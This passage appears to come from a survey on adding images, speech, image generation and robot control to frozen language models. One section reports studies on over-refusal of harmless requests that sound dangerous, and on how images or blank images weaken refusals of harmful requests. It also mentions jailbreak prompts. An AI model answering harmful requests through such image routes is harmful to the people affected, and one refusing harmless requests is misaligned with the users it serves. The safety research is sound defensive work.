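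| Task | No image examples | 4 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 84.3 | 103.2 | 113.8 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 50.6 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 31.6 | 39.6 | 49.8 |
| MSVD-QA (questions about videos) | 35.6 | 41.7 | 52.3 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 35.0 | 36.5 | 37.9 |

The design helps explain this. Each word attends directly to only one image, so the new layers handle a prompt with 32 images the same way as a prompt with one. The frozen self-attention has to connect the examples, and it had already learned from sequences of 2,048 tokens to relate distant parts of a text.

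A frozen backbone was not enough for good few-shot performance, which also depended on the training data. When Alayrac and colleagues removed the web pages from the training data of their smallest model, leaving only single images or videos with captions, its overall score with four examples fell from 70.7 to 53.4. The choice of examples also matters. On ImageNet, the largest model scored 66.4 percent with 16 random examples and 76.0 percent with 16 chosen from a pool of 5,000 for their similarity to the test image. Similar images often share a label, so part of that gain may come from copying the examples' labels.

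Examples can also raise a score without teaching the model anything about images. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tested this with GPT-J, a frozen 6-billion-parameter language model. They connected it to several frozen vision encoders, training only one linear map for each, and ran a blind control on VQAv2:

| Encoder | How it was trained | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples |
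|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind control) | – | 20.6 | 35.1 | 37.0 |
| NFRN50, random weights | untrained | 25.3 | 36.2 | 37.4 |
| BEIT | to predict hidden parts of pictures | 24.9 | 34.4 | 31.7 |
| NFRN50 | to classify pictures by name | 27.6 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| CLIP | to match pictures with captions | 33.3 | 39.9 | 40.3 |

Four examples raised the blind score by 16 points, probably because they showed the model what kind of answer to give. The CLIP images added 12.7 points without examples but about 3 with four examples. Even an untrained encoder added nearly 5 points without examples, so some of the benefit from an image prompt may have little to do with the picture. The main Flamingo results do not include a blind control, so it is unclear how much of the improvement with 32 examples depends on the images in those examples.

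### Guesses from language habits

A frozen backbone also keeps its weaknesses. Alayrac and colleagues write that the language model's priors may contribute to Flamingo's hallucinations and ungrounded guesses. They also warn that Flamingo inherits the language model's tendency to produce offensive or biased text and its difficulty with sequences longer than those it was trained on.

Merullo and colleagues describe how a model can correctly mention an object in an image without having detected it. A model that recognises a beach may mention someone building a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text. If the picture does contain a sandcastle, the model will seem to have detected it.

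The same habit can outweigh weak evidence from an image. If the text makes "sandcastle" 20 times as likely as "tent", and the image favours "tent" by a factor of 5, "sandcastle" is still 4 times as likely. A better projector could supply stronger evidence from the image, but changing the habit would require training the language model.

Unclear visual information can be worse than none. With four examples, GPT-J scored 5 points lower when given images encoded by BEIT than when given no images. Merullo and colleagues think this happened because BEIT's features do not match the categories that words name.

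### Why a linear map is enough

A frozen language model's ability to use images needs explaining. Merullo and colleagues connected the image encoder to the language model with only a linear map because it can rotate, stretch and combine features but cannot do more complex processing. If this works, the encoder must already represent images in a form the language model can use with little conversion.

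CIDEr scores a caption by how closely its wording matches what people wrote about the same picture. On COCO, captions scored about 5 with untrained encoders, 22.3 with BEIT, 36.2 with NFRN50 and 54.9 with CLIP. A version of MAGMA with CLIP, which also trained the encoder and layers inside the language model, scored 47.5. The encoder's own training made a large difference, as BEIT's score rose to 51.0 after further training to classify pictures.

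BEIT, an image encoder that never trained on words, conveyed an animal's properties to the frozen model but often failed to convey which animal it was. When the model captioned photographs of 50 kinds of animal, it named the right one 59 percent of the time with CLIP, 43 percent with NFRN50 and 13 percent with BEIT. When it named the wrong animal, that animal had about as many of the real animal's properties, such as claws or stripes, when the encoder was BEIT as when it was CLIP or NFRN50.

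These results show that a linear map can deliver useful information, but not that images and words have the same internal structure, because GPT-J's 28 nonlinear layers come after the map and could do much of the conversion. The encoders also supplied different numbers of vectors, from 2 for NFRN50 to 196 for BEIT, so the differences in their results may not come only from their training.

### Neurons that turn images into words

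Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for the conversion inside GPT-J, using the same linear map from BEIT. They first found the five words closest to each image vector and scored how well these matched the picture. The map had not turned the pictures into recognisable words, since the closest words scored 19.17, no better than random vectors at 19.22, while the model's own captions scored 23.62.

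They then examined the units in the feed-forward networks. A feed-forward network adds the following to the running vector:

m = Σₖ aₖ wₖ

where aₖ is the activation of unit k and wₖ is a fixed vector. Multiplying wₖ by the model's output matrix shows which words the unit makes more likely. One unit in layer 14 responded to horses in pictures and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". GPT-J was frozen, so it must have learned the link between this unit and those words from text.

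To find the units that mattered for a word c in a caption, they calculated

gₖ = zₖ · ∂y_c/∂zₖ

where zₖ is the unit's value before its activation function and y_c is the model's score for the word. Switching off the 6,400 units with the highest values of g, about 1.4 percent of the total, lowered the word's probability by 80 percent on average. Switching off the same number of random units in the same layers had little effect.

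This is good evidence that a small share of the units is needed to name what is in the picture. It is weaker evidence that these units are specialised for concepts, because the team chose them for their effect on the word and only about half of the top units promoted recognisable words. The study also covers only one model, whose encoder was not trained on language.

### Do images use separate parts of the model?

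A frozen model might process images with weights that it rarely uses for text. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, tested this in models with up to 7 billion parameters, using images, video and audio. For each dataset, they kept only the most important weights, judged by each weight's size and the strength of its inputs, and measured the overlap between the selections:

overlap = weights in both selections / weights in either selection

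The weights selected for two sets of questions about images had an overlap of 0.69. The overlap was 0.67 between images and sound, and 0.65 between images and text. Some overlap is inevitable because selection depends partly on a weight's size, which is the same for every input. But images overlapped with text almost as much as with other images, so there was little sign of a separate image network. Using the weights selected for one kind of input on another usually lowered performance only slightly.

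The image and text vectors stayed far apart. In one model, their cosine similarity was about 0.1 in the running vectors but reached 0.45 inside the layers. Shukor and Cord attribute part of this difference to normalisation, which rescales each vector before the layer processes it. Image vectors were often much longer than text vectors, and rescaling made their lengths comparable. Each layer then added a small update, so the vectors could remain different while the same weights processed both.

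Models whose image and text vectors were more similar did better on image tasks and described fewer objects that were not in the image. Shukor and Cord conclude that poor alignment between these vectors is the main cause of such errors. But their evidence is a correlation across models and training stages, and further training could improve both alignment and accuracy without one causing the other.

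### Do concepts arrive already formed?

Researchers disagree about whether the projector outputs vectors that already represent concepts or the language model forms the concepts itself. *LangBridge* (Liao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found image vectors near related words, such as the vector for a patch of green apple near "Green" and "Apple". This seems to contradict the results for GPT-J and GLM-5.2, whose image vectors were no closer to relevant words than random vectors.

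*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation, which is that the answer depends on the language model. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues trained projectors for nine combinations of three frozen language models and three encoders, then compared the image vectors with the embedding table. The nearest words described the picture for 34 to 62 percent of vectors in OLMo, but for fewer than 20 percent in Qwen2.

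They then compared the image vectors with word vectors from different layers of the model, collected from about three million captions. A word's vector starts out the same in every sentence but changes from layer to layer as the model takes in the context. Across these nine models and six publicly released ones, the closest match gave a relevant description for 68 percent of image vectors, compared with 32 percent for the embedding table. Image vectors entering the first layer often resembled text vectors from layers 8 to 16. A projector can therefore skip the early stage in which the model works out what a word means in context.

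The measure is lenient because a vector counts as interpretable if any of five words matches something in the image. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether these matches affect the model's answers.

Studies with sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a few features with recognisable meanings, disagree about whether image vectors match the language model's features in the early layers. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* finds that they match only in the middle and later layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that this delay does not occur in every model.

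Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViCA*, stopped the feed-forward networks in LLaVA-1.5 from updating image vectors. Performance fell to 71 percent of its original level, but retraining brought it back to 99 percent. The original model depended on these updates, but evidently it can do almost as well without them after retraining. The result may not apply to frozen models, because LLaVA's language model had been trained on images.

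### Reading and changing concepts in GLM-5.2

Lee and colleagues studied the question in GLM-5.2 with two methods. The logit lens multiplies a vector h from inside the model by the output vector u for a word, as if h had already reached the last layer. The Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, allows for what the remaining layers will do. It replaces u with

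v = average of ∂(u · h_final)/∂h

where h_final is the vector after the last layer.

Suppose the remaining layers swap a vector's two coordinates, and the output vector for "dog" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives the vector (1, 0) a score of 0 for "dog", even though the later layers will turn it into (0, 1). The Jacobian lens takes the swap into account, so v is (1, 0) and the score is 1.

In pictures of a dog on grass, the logit lens identified the dog only in the middle layers, while the Jacobian lens did so by layer 12 of 78. On six pictures of dogs and six of cats, the Jacobian lens distinguished the two animals from the first layer onward. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50 and often labeled patches of cat as "dog". A simple classifier could separate objects from their background using the projector's output alone, and the language model's layers barely improved this separation.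 Lee and colleagues conclude that the encoder and projector supply the concepts, and the language model translates them into words.

The classifier is weak evidence for this, because separating an object from its background is easier than identifying it. The Jacobian lens shows that the information is present early in a form that later layers can use, but those layers may still be important.

They also tested whether the directions found with the lens affect the model's answers. They added the direction for "cat" to the image vectors of a dog, scaled to a fifth of those vectors' average length. In 22 to 24 of 24 cases, "cat" became more likely than "dog", and the model's answers changed too. Three other kinds of direction, including random ones, worked in at most one case. Adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question never worked. The model still reported the dog's colour correctly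 in 11 of 12 cases, so the change affected the kind of animal without destroying the other information.

The same method changed at most one of 12 answers in the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, although these models identified the unaltered pictures correctly. The Jacobian lens also worked poorly on them. The evidence that concepts arrive already formed is therefore strong only for GLM-5.2. Its size might explain the difference, but it also comes from another model family and had different reinforcement training.

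## Do refusals of harmful requests survive the addition of images?

Finetuning a language model on images usually makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests in plain text, even when developers remove harmful examples from the training data. Freezing the backbone prevents this if text-only prompts bypass the new modules, but refusals may still weaken when a prompt contains an image. None of the studies described here compares refusals in the same system trained with a frozen and a finetuned backbone, so the evidence on freezing is indirect.

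A model can also make the opposite error and refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A change in training often reduces one error while increasing the other.

### Text refusals after multimodal finetuning

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave the same text-only prompts to several vision-language models and to their original backbones. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

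| Model | Multimodal training | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | none | 90.5 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | full finetuning | 73.5 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LoRA | 69.0 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | full finetuning, cleaned data | 77.5 | 16.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LoRA, cleaned data | 78.5 | 12.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | none | 94.5 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | full finetuning | 90.0 | 14.8 |
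| Llama 2 Chat 7B | none | 97.0 | 31.6 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | LoRA | 83.5 | 11.2 |

Every finetuned model refused fewer requests of both kinds. A method from signal detection theory can show whether a model has become worse at telling them apart or just more willing to answer. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. Then

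separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher threshold means that the model refuses less. On XSTest, Vicuna 7B has a separation of 1.95 and a threshold of −0.33, while the fully finetuned LLaVA has a separation of 1.98 and a threshold of 0.36. Finetuning therefore raised the threshold but left the separation almost unchanged, and the same is true of the 13-billion-parameter pair. On this test, LLaVA seems to have kept its ability to distinguish harmful requests but become more likely to answer them.

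When trained on the original data, the LoRA version of LLaVA 7B refused fewer harmful requests than the fully finetuned version. After Zong and colleagues removed 247 training examples that a safety classifier had marked as harmful, the two versions refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA picks up a small number of harmful examples more readily than full finetuning does. But removing the examples restored only part of the refusals lost in finetuning, so those examples can't be the whole cause.

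Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, found a larger loss with filtered data. They removed examples with unsafe text or images, then trained Llama 2 Chat 7B with the LLaVA recipe. The average share of harmful answers on two text-only benchmarks rose from 10.4 to 54.4 percent. Most of the increase came from WildJailbreak, whose prompts are designed to get past refusals. On SorryBench, harmful answers rose from 6.5 to 26.2 percent.

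The same training left the model's average on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages at 51.4 percent. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the change in refusals.

Lee, Kim and colleagues also tried freezing some of the backbone's 32 layers. In this comparison, 58.6 percent of the fully finetuned model's answers to text were harmful. Freezing layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to refusals, reduced this to 41.3 percent without lowering accuracy on images. Freezing layers 0 to 5 or 15 to 31 did not help. Freezing the right layers can therefore preserve some refusals, but even the best version gave far more harmful answers than the original model.

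### The same request with an image

If the text path is exactly preserved, a frozen model refuses the same text requests as before and makes the same mistakes. When a request includes an image, the model's decision to refuse depends on internal states that the original safety training never covered. A projector trained only on examples with helpful answers could also produce vectors that push the model towards answering, much as GLM-5.2's projector learned to suppress reasoning.

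*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang et al., 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on 1,110 harmful requests that can be answered without the accompanying image. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.5 percent of the requests with the original harmless images, 56.9 percent with blank images, and 1.9 percent as plain text. The paper describes the text-only results as the backbone's, but they come from LLaVA's language model after finetuning. All three conditions therefore use the same weights, so the difference must come from the input. The experiment does not show how the original Vicuna would have behaved with a projector.

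The team then compared the model's internal states at the last position of the prompt, just before it starts to answer. Prompts with images, even blank ones, formed a separate group from text-only prompts. The team concluded that images move these states away from the region where the model learned to refuse. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) supports a link between representations and refusals. It found a correlation of 0.78 between the gap separating image and text representations after multimodal pretraining and the rate of unsafe answers after finetuning. The study measured safety only after finetuning, so it does not show what happens with a frozen backbone.

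In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly. They gave four open models 972 requests, once as plain text and once with an image that conveyed part of the meaning. Refusal rates fell by an average of 31.6 percentage points. LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5 percent of the harmful requests with images. The refusal rates of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision fell from about 80 percent to below 50 percent. Refusal rates also fell in two commercial models, by 26.0 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 22.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

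The models had mostly understood the requests. When they did not refuse, their answers addressed the harmful intent in 83 to 98 percent of cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues found a boundary in the models' internal states beyond which text prompts usually led to a refusal. When they pushed the states for image prompts across this boundary, the models refused, even when the request was harmless. This is good evidence that the models still had the ability to refuse and that the images had kept them from using it.

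Llama 3.2 comes closest to a test of a frozen backbone. If Meta kept the language model frozen in every stage, the fall in refusals came from how the original weights process image prompts. But refusals fell by a similar amount in Qwen2.5-VL. Without a finetuned version of Llama 3.2, we cannot tell whether freezing made the fall smaller or larger.

### Images can also increase refusals

A blank image does not weaken refusals in every model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave 17 open models 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, with and without a blank image. They tested five of the models with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings in all. Adding the image clearly increased refusals in ten settings and reduced them in seven. Some of the results were:

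| Model | Harmful refused, text only (%) | Harmful refused, blank image (%) | Harmless refused, text only (%) | Harmless refused, blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1 | 96.8 | 40.0 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.9 | 92.5 | 4.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.1 | 97.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 |
| Pixtral 12B | 48.2 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, cleaned data | 61.8 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 4.8 |
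| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 90.7 | 71.0 | 22.9 | 3.0 |

In all 14 settings where refusal rates for both kinds of request changed clearly, they changed in the same direction. As with finetuning on XSTest, the main effect was on the threshold for refusing. An ordinary photograph had almost the same effect as a blank image, while neutral text of the same length usually did not.

A blank image is a poor substitute for having no image. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, used one to simulate text-only input when they compared three vision-language models with their backbones. All three gave more harmful answers than their backbones, according to the researchers' own labels. But every prompt to the vision-language models included an image, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of finetuning from the effect of the image.

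Zhang, Feng and colleagues traced part of the effect to the last positions before the answer. In most of their settings, the image came after the request, so it could not have changed how the model processed the request. When they stopped later positions from attending to the image in Qwen3-VL-8B, refusals of 100 harmless requests fell from 82 to 55, close to the text-only figure of 46. They also measured the average change the image made to the model's internal state at the last position. Adding this change to the internal state on text-only prompts raised refusals from 44 to 65, while adding a random change of the same size lowered them to 39.

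Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request. Five of their ten models refused more than 90 percent of direct harmful requests under every image condition. Much of the disagreement is probably because they selected requests that models consistently refused as text. If a model refuses 98 percent of such requests, raising its refusal threshold by 0.5 lowers the rate only to about 94 percent, whereas the same change lowers a 60 percent refusal rate to about 40 percent.

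Their own results also show that adding an unrelated harmful image can make models refuse many more harmless requests. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 2.0 percent of ordinary questions without an image and 25.4 percent with one. For Gemma 4 31B, the rate rose from 1.8 to 17.4 percent.

### Adding safety examples to the training

The simplest remedy is to train the model on examples of appropriate refusals. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a dataset of 2,000 images and about 3,000 requests and responses. Mixing it into LLaVA 7B's training data raised refusals of harmful XSTest requests from 73.5 to 96.0 percent. On VLGuard's test of harmful requests about harmless images, the share the model answered fell from 87.5 to 0.9 percent. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 8.8 to 17.6 percent, still below Vicuna's 26.0 percent.

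An already trained LLaVA model refused 58.4 percent of harmless requests after further training on VLGuard alone. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples to the training data reduced this to 19.2 percent, and full finetuning on the combined data took less than an hour on two GPUs. Text-only safety examples helped with text requests but did little for requests with images.

Lee, Kim and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training. The first four rows below use Llama 2 Chat, and the last three use Tulu 2, which has the same architecture.

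| Training | Harmful answers, text (%) | Harmful answers, with images (%) | Harmless text requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 Chat | 10.4 | – | 68.0 |
| Visual finetuning | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Visual finetuning with VLGuard mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Visual finetuning, then VLGuard | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
| Tulu 2, visual finetuning | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| The same, then text-only preference training | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
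| The same, then preference training with images | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

Mixing VLGuard into the finetuning data almost eliminated harmful answers to image prompts but left most of the loss of refusals on text prompts. Training on VLGuard after finetuning fixed both problems, but the model then often refused harmless requests. This training also lowered average accuracy on three image benchmarks from 64.3 to 42.3 percent. Most of that drop came from one benchmark, MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2 to 2.0 percent. MME questions have two possible answers, so a score this far below 50 percent probably means the model had stopped answering in a form the scoring program accepted.

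Over-refusal rates depend heavily on the test set-up. Zong and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat refused 31.6 percent of the harmless XSTest requests, less than half of Lee, Kim and colleagues' figure. Using phrase lists to detect refusals can also inflate the rates. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) notes that VLGuard's list includes terms such as "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can appear in helpful answers, so it treats its over-refusal rates as upper bounds.

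Lee, Kim and colleagues got a better balance between safety and image accuracy by averaging the weights of two finetuned models, giving 40 percent weight to one trained on VLGuard and 60 percent to one trained further on conversations about images. The merged model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of text and image prompts, and its image accuracy was 61.6 percent. The method worked less well with Vicuna, where the merged model's image accuracy was 49.4 percent, compared with 61.1 percent before safety training.

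### Correcting the internal states

Liu, Shang and colleagues tried to undo the shift while the model runs, without changing any weights. They estimate the effect of having an image by comparing the state for the text alone with the state for the same text and a meaningless image. They then add the difference to the state for the real prompt:

h_corrected = h_image + α (h_text − h_meaningless)

Suppose that the value along one coordinate is 3 with text alone, 1 with a meaningless image added, and 1.5 with the real image instead. With α = 1, the corrected value is 1.5 + (3 − 1) = 3.5. The correction removes the estimated effect of having any image but keeps the difference between the real image and a meaningless one.

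Using one average direction for the whole dataset reduced LLaVA 7B's unsafe answers from 61.5 to 5.4 percent. Calculating a separate correction for each request reduced them to 3.2 percent, but the model then has to process every request two more times, once without the image and once with a meaningless image. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell by about two points with either method. Setting α too high made the answers less useful. Neither of the two usefulness tests includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown. A fixed direction may also work poorly for some models, since images make certain models refuse too much.

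*MMAligner* instead trains the model to move harmful image prompts back across the refusal boundary, while keeping the states for harmless prompts close to their original values. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful image prompts to 99 percent and lowered scores on general tests by less than 2 percent. It adds no computation at inference, but any change to the backbone's weights removes the guarantee that the model handles text exactly as the original did.

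The correction at inference suits a frozen backbone better because software can restrict it to prompts with images, but Liu, Shang and colleagues did not test it on a frozen backbone. A developer could also add refusal examples while training only the adapter. None of these studies tested this, and the resulting refusals would need testing against prompts strong enough to override the adapter.

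## Does the trade-off hold for speech, image generation and robot control?

Most research on frozen backbones concerns models that take pictures and answer in text. Speech should be easier, because the backbone could already process a spoken question if it were written out as text. Image generation and robot control should be harder, because they require outputs that a language model never learned to produce.

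### Spoken questions

In *Freeze-Omni*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) built a voice assistant around Qwen2-7B-Instruct without changing any of its weights. A speech encoder with about 350 million parameters and a small adapter turn sound into 12.5 vectors per second, which enter the backbone much as image vectors from a projector do. They began by training the encoder to transcribe 110,000 hours of speech, first alone and then through the frozen language model.

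For the last stage, the team had Qwen2 write answers to 60,000 multi-turn text conversations and converted the questions to synthetic speech. They then trained only a few prompt vectors, which lead the model to answer a spoken question as it would answer the written one. Because Qwen2 had written the target answers, this training did not push it towards a new style. Lee and colleagues' projector, by contrast, was trained on answers with empty reasoning blocks, and it suppressed reasoning.

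The table compares accuracy on spoken questions with the backbone's accuracy on the same questions in text form. Moshi is a speech model whose developers trained its backbone, Helium.

| Test | Qwen2, text | Freeze-Omni, voice | Helium, text | Moshi, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 45.1 | 44.7 | 32.3 | 26.6 |
| LlaMA-Questions | 77.7 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 62.3 |
| TriviaQA | 63.9 | 53.9 | 56.4 | 22.8 |

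Wang and colleagues conclude that Freeze-Omni is equally intelligent in speech and text. That is fair for Web Questions, but Freeze-Omni lost ten points on TriviaQA, about a sixth of its score. Moshi lost more on all three tests, including well over half its score on TriviaQA. But freezing may not be the reason Freeze-Omni lost less, because the two systems have different backbones and training data, and Moshi's scores come from its developers' own evaluation.

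Some of Freeze-Omni's loss probably comes from speech recognition errors. Its encoder got 3.8 percent of words wrong on clear English recordings and 9.8 percent on harder ones, and one wrong name can make a trivia question unanswerable. Giving Qwen2 a transcript from the same encoder would show how much of the loss these errors explain, but the comparison did not include this control.

Freeze-Omni's training also did not reward representing tone of voice. If one person says "I'm fine" cheerfully and another says it through tears, the transcripts are identical, so an encoder trained on transcripts can discard the difference. The last stage could not teach tone either, because it used synthetic voices and answers written from text alone. The limitation therefore comes at least partly from the training targets. Wang and colleagues plan to add emotion understanding with a more general audio encoder,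 still keeping the language model frozen. Their three tests use factual questions, so they don't show whether a frozen backbone could respond well to tone if the encoder supplied it.

### Parallel weights for images

Many image generators learn to predict random noise that developers have added to pictures. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove a little at a time.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LMFusion*, tried to teach this to Llama 3 8B. When they froze the whole language model and trained only the small networks that carry image data in and out, it did much worse at both captioning and generation than a finetuned version. They then gave every layer a second set of weights, copied from the originals. Text positions use the frozen originals and image positions use the trainable copies. For the vector hⱼ at position j, the layer computes

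qⱼ = W_Q hⱼ,  kⱼ = W_K hⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V hⱼ

with the text matrices if j is a word and the image matrices if j is part of a picture. All positions then take part in the same attention calculation:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The attention weights aᵢⱼ sum to 1 over words and image patches together. Suppose the model is drawing a picture from the prompt "a grey cat". A patch's query, computed by the trainable matrices, can match the key that the frozen matrices computed for "grey", so the patch receives information from that word. Words and patches then go through separate feed-forward networks.

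In Flamingo, text vectors pass through both the original layers and the inserted ones, and the image vectors stay fixed. With parallel weights, text vectors pass only through the original weights, while image vectors pass through their own weights in every layer and change at each one. A prompt without an image never uses the image weights, so text-only behaviour stays exactly the same without a bypass. The model has twice as many parameters, but each position uses only half of them.

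LMFusion's text scores were identical to Llama 3's. For comparison, Shi and colleagues finetuned the ordinary Llama 3 on the same kind of data. Its HellaSwag score dropped by 15 percent at first and was still 7 percent below the original at the end, even though half the training tokens came from text-only data. Cutting the language model's learning rate to a tenth reduced the gap to 2 percent but weakened the image abilities. The frozen model with parallel weights also did better on images than the finetuned model with the same number of trainable parameters, although it needed more memory.

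Both the separate attention matrices and the separate feed-forward networks mattered. Separating only the feed-forward networks made captioning slightly worse and image generation much worse. This fits the Idefics2 experiments, in which a system with only input-side additions improved greatly once LoRA could adjust the attention matrices.

### Four ways to add image generation

*X-Fusion* (Mo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs on Llama 3.2 1B. Its own design gives each layer a frozen text block and a trainable vision block, both of which can process the whole sequence. The model keeps the text block's output for words and the vision block's output for image positions. Image positions can therefore use keys and values that the vision block computes for the words, whereas in LMFusion they have to use those from the frozen text weights.

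| Design | MMLU | Image error (FID, lower is better) | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 32.2 | – | – |
| Whole model finetuned | 25.0 | 19.1 | 30.2 |
| Frozen, with added gated blocks | 32.2 | 24.5 | 14.5 |
| Frozen, with separate matrices, similar to LMFusion | 32.2 | 20.2 | 30.9 |
| Frozen, with two blocks (X-Fusion) | 32.2 | 14.2 | 31.3 |

Finetuning reduced the MMLU score to the level of guessing, but the original model was only seven points above guessing, and the training consisted of image-caption pairs with no text replay. The result is weak evidence of how much a larger model would lose with better data.

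The gated version adds the new block's output to the frozen block's output through a gate like Flamingo's. As written, this changes text positions too, so the unchanged MMLU score presumably means that the software skipped the new blocks for text. Mo and colleagues also offer an option that mixes the vision block's output into the text vectors:

text vector = α · (text block) + β · (vision block)

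This improved both captioning and generation. However, it no longer automatically guarantees the original model's behavior on text, because the result equals the original only when α is 1 and β is 0. Software would have to restore those values for prompts without an image.

### Borrowing an existing image generator

*Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries* (Pan, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) connects a backbone that could already process images to a separate image generator. It adds 64 learned vectors, called queries, after the prompt. As the queries pass through the frozen backbone, they collect information from the words and pictures in the prompt. A trained connector then converts the results into the kind of input the generator takes.

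Earlier positions cannot attend to later ones, so the queries cannot affect how the backbone processes the prompt. If a user wants a text answer, the software leaves the queries out and the original model answers. This preserves the model's ability to understand both images and text.

The team compared frozen and trained backbones in a small system with a 0.5-billion-parameter multimodal model and a 0.6-billion-parameter generator. GenEval and DPG-Bench test how well a picture matches its description.

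| Backbone | Generator | FID (lower is better) | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | frozen | 7.43 | 0.56 | 75.4 |
| Trained | frozen | 7.75 | 0.58 | 79.0 |
| Frozen | trained | 6.06 | 0.61 | 76.7 |
| Trained | trained | 6.28 | 0.61 | 79.4 |

Freezing the backbone slightly improved picture quality but lowered the DPG-Bench score by about three points. That gap may not be inherent to freezing, because the fully frozen version scored 78.4 with 512 queries instead of 64, almost as much as the trained backbone scored with 64. The trained version might also improve with more queries.

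The system used the backbone's knowledge when generating images. When asked for the flag of the country where Yellowstone National Park is located, it drew the flag of the United States. Pan and colleagues criticise LMFusion because it requires a new image module for every language model and cannot reuse existing generators. Their approach avoids both problems but needs a good existing generator.

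### Robot control and knowledge insulation

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the spoon in the bin", and outputs a robot's next movements. Its backbone is already a vision-language model, so the abilities to preserve include understanding images as well as language.

Some models write movements as tokens, which is slow. π0-FAST, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. The company's π0 instead uses a small network called an action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into movements in a few steps. Like the image weights in LMFusion, the expert has its own matrices but shares attention with the backbone. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the later π0.5 uses the same design, while another robot model, GR00T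 N1.7, supplies the backbone's output through cross-attention.

A new action expert starts with random weights, and its errors can send misleading gradients into the backbone. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the example of a π0 robot that ignored an instruction to put a spoon in the bin and picked up a piece of trash instead. Their remedy, knowledge insulation, lets the expert use the backbone's keys and values but blocks the gradients that would flow back through them. For an action position i and a backbone position j, the attention score and the information received become

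scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ · sg(kⱼ)

informationᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ · sg(vⱼ)

The stop-gradient operator sg leaves a value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. *FineART* (2026) shows that the gradient of the action expert's loss is therefore zero for every backbone weight.

A small example shows what this prevents. Suppose the backbone computes k = θ = 2, the expert computes the movement wk with a random starting weight w = −0.5, and the correct movement is 1. The output is −1, so the error is −2. Without insulation, the gradient for θ is −2 × −0.5 = 1, and training lowers θ only because the random w is negative. With insulation, θ gets no gradient from this loss. The gradient for w is −2 × 2 = −4, so training raises w towards 0.5, which would give the correct movement.

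The backbone still changes during this training, because it learns to predict the same movements as tokens and also trains on captions and questions about images. The action tokens are used only to train the backbone, while the faster expert controls the robot. Insulation therefore protects the backbone from one source of damage, but its final behaviour still depends on the other training data, as it does with text replay.

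### Frozen, insulated and fully trained backbones

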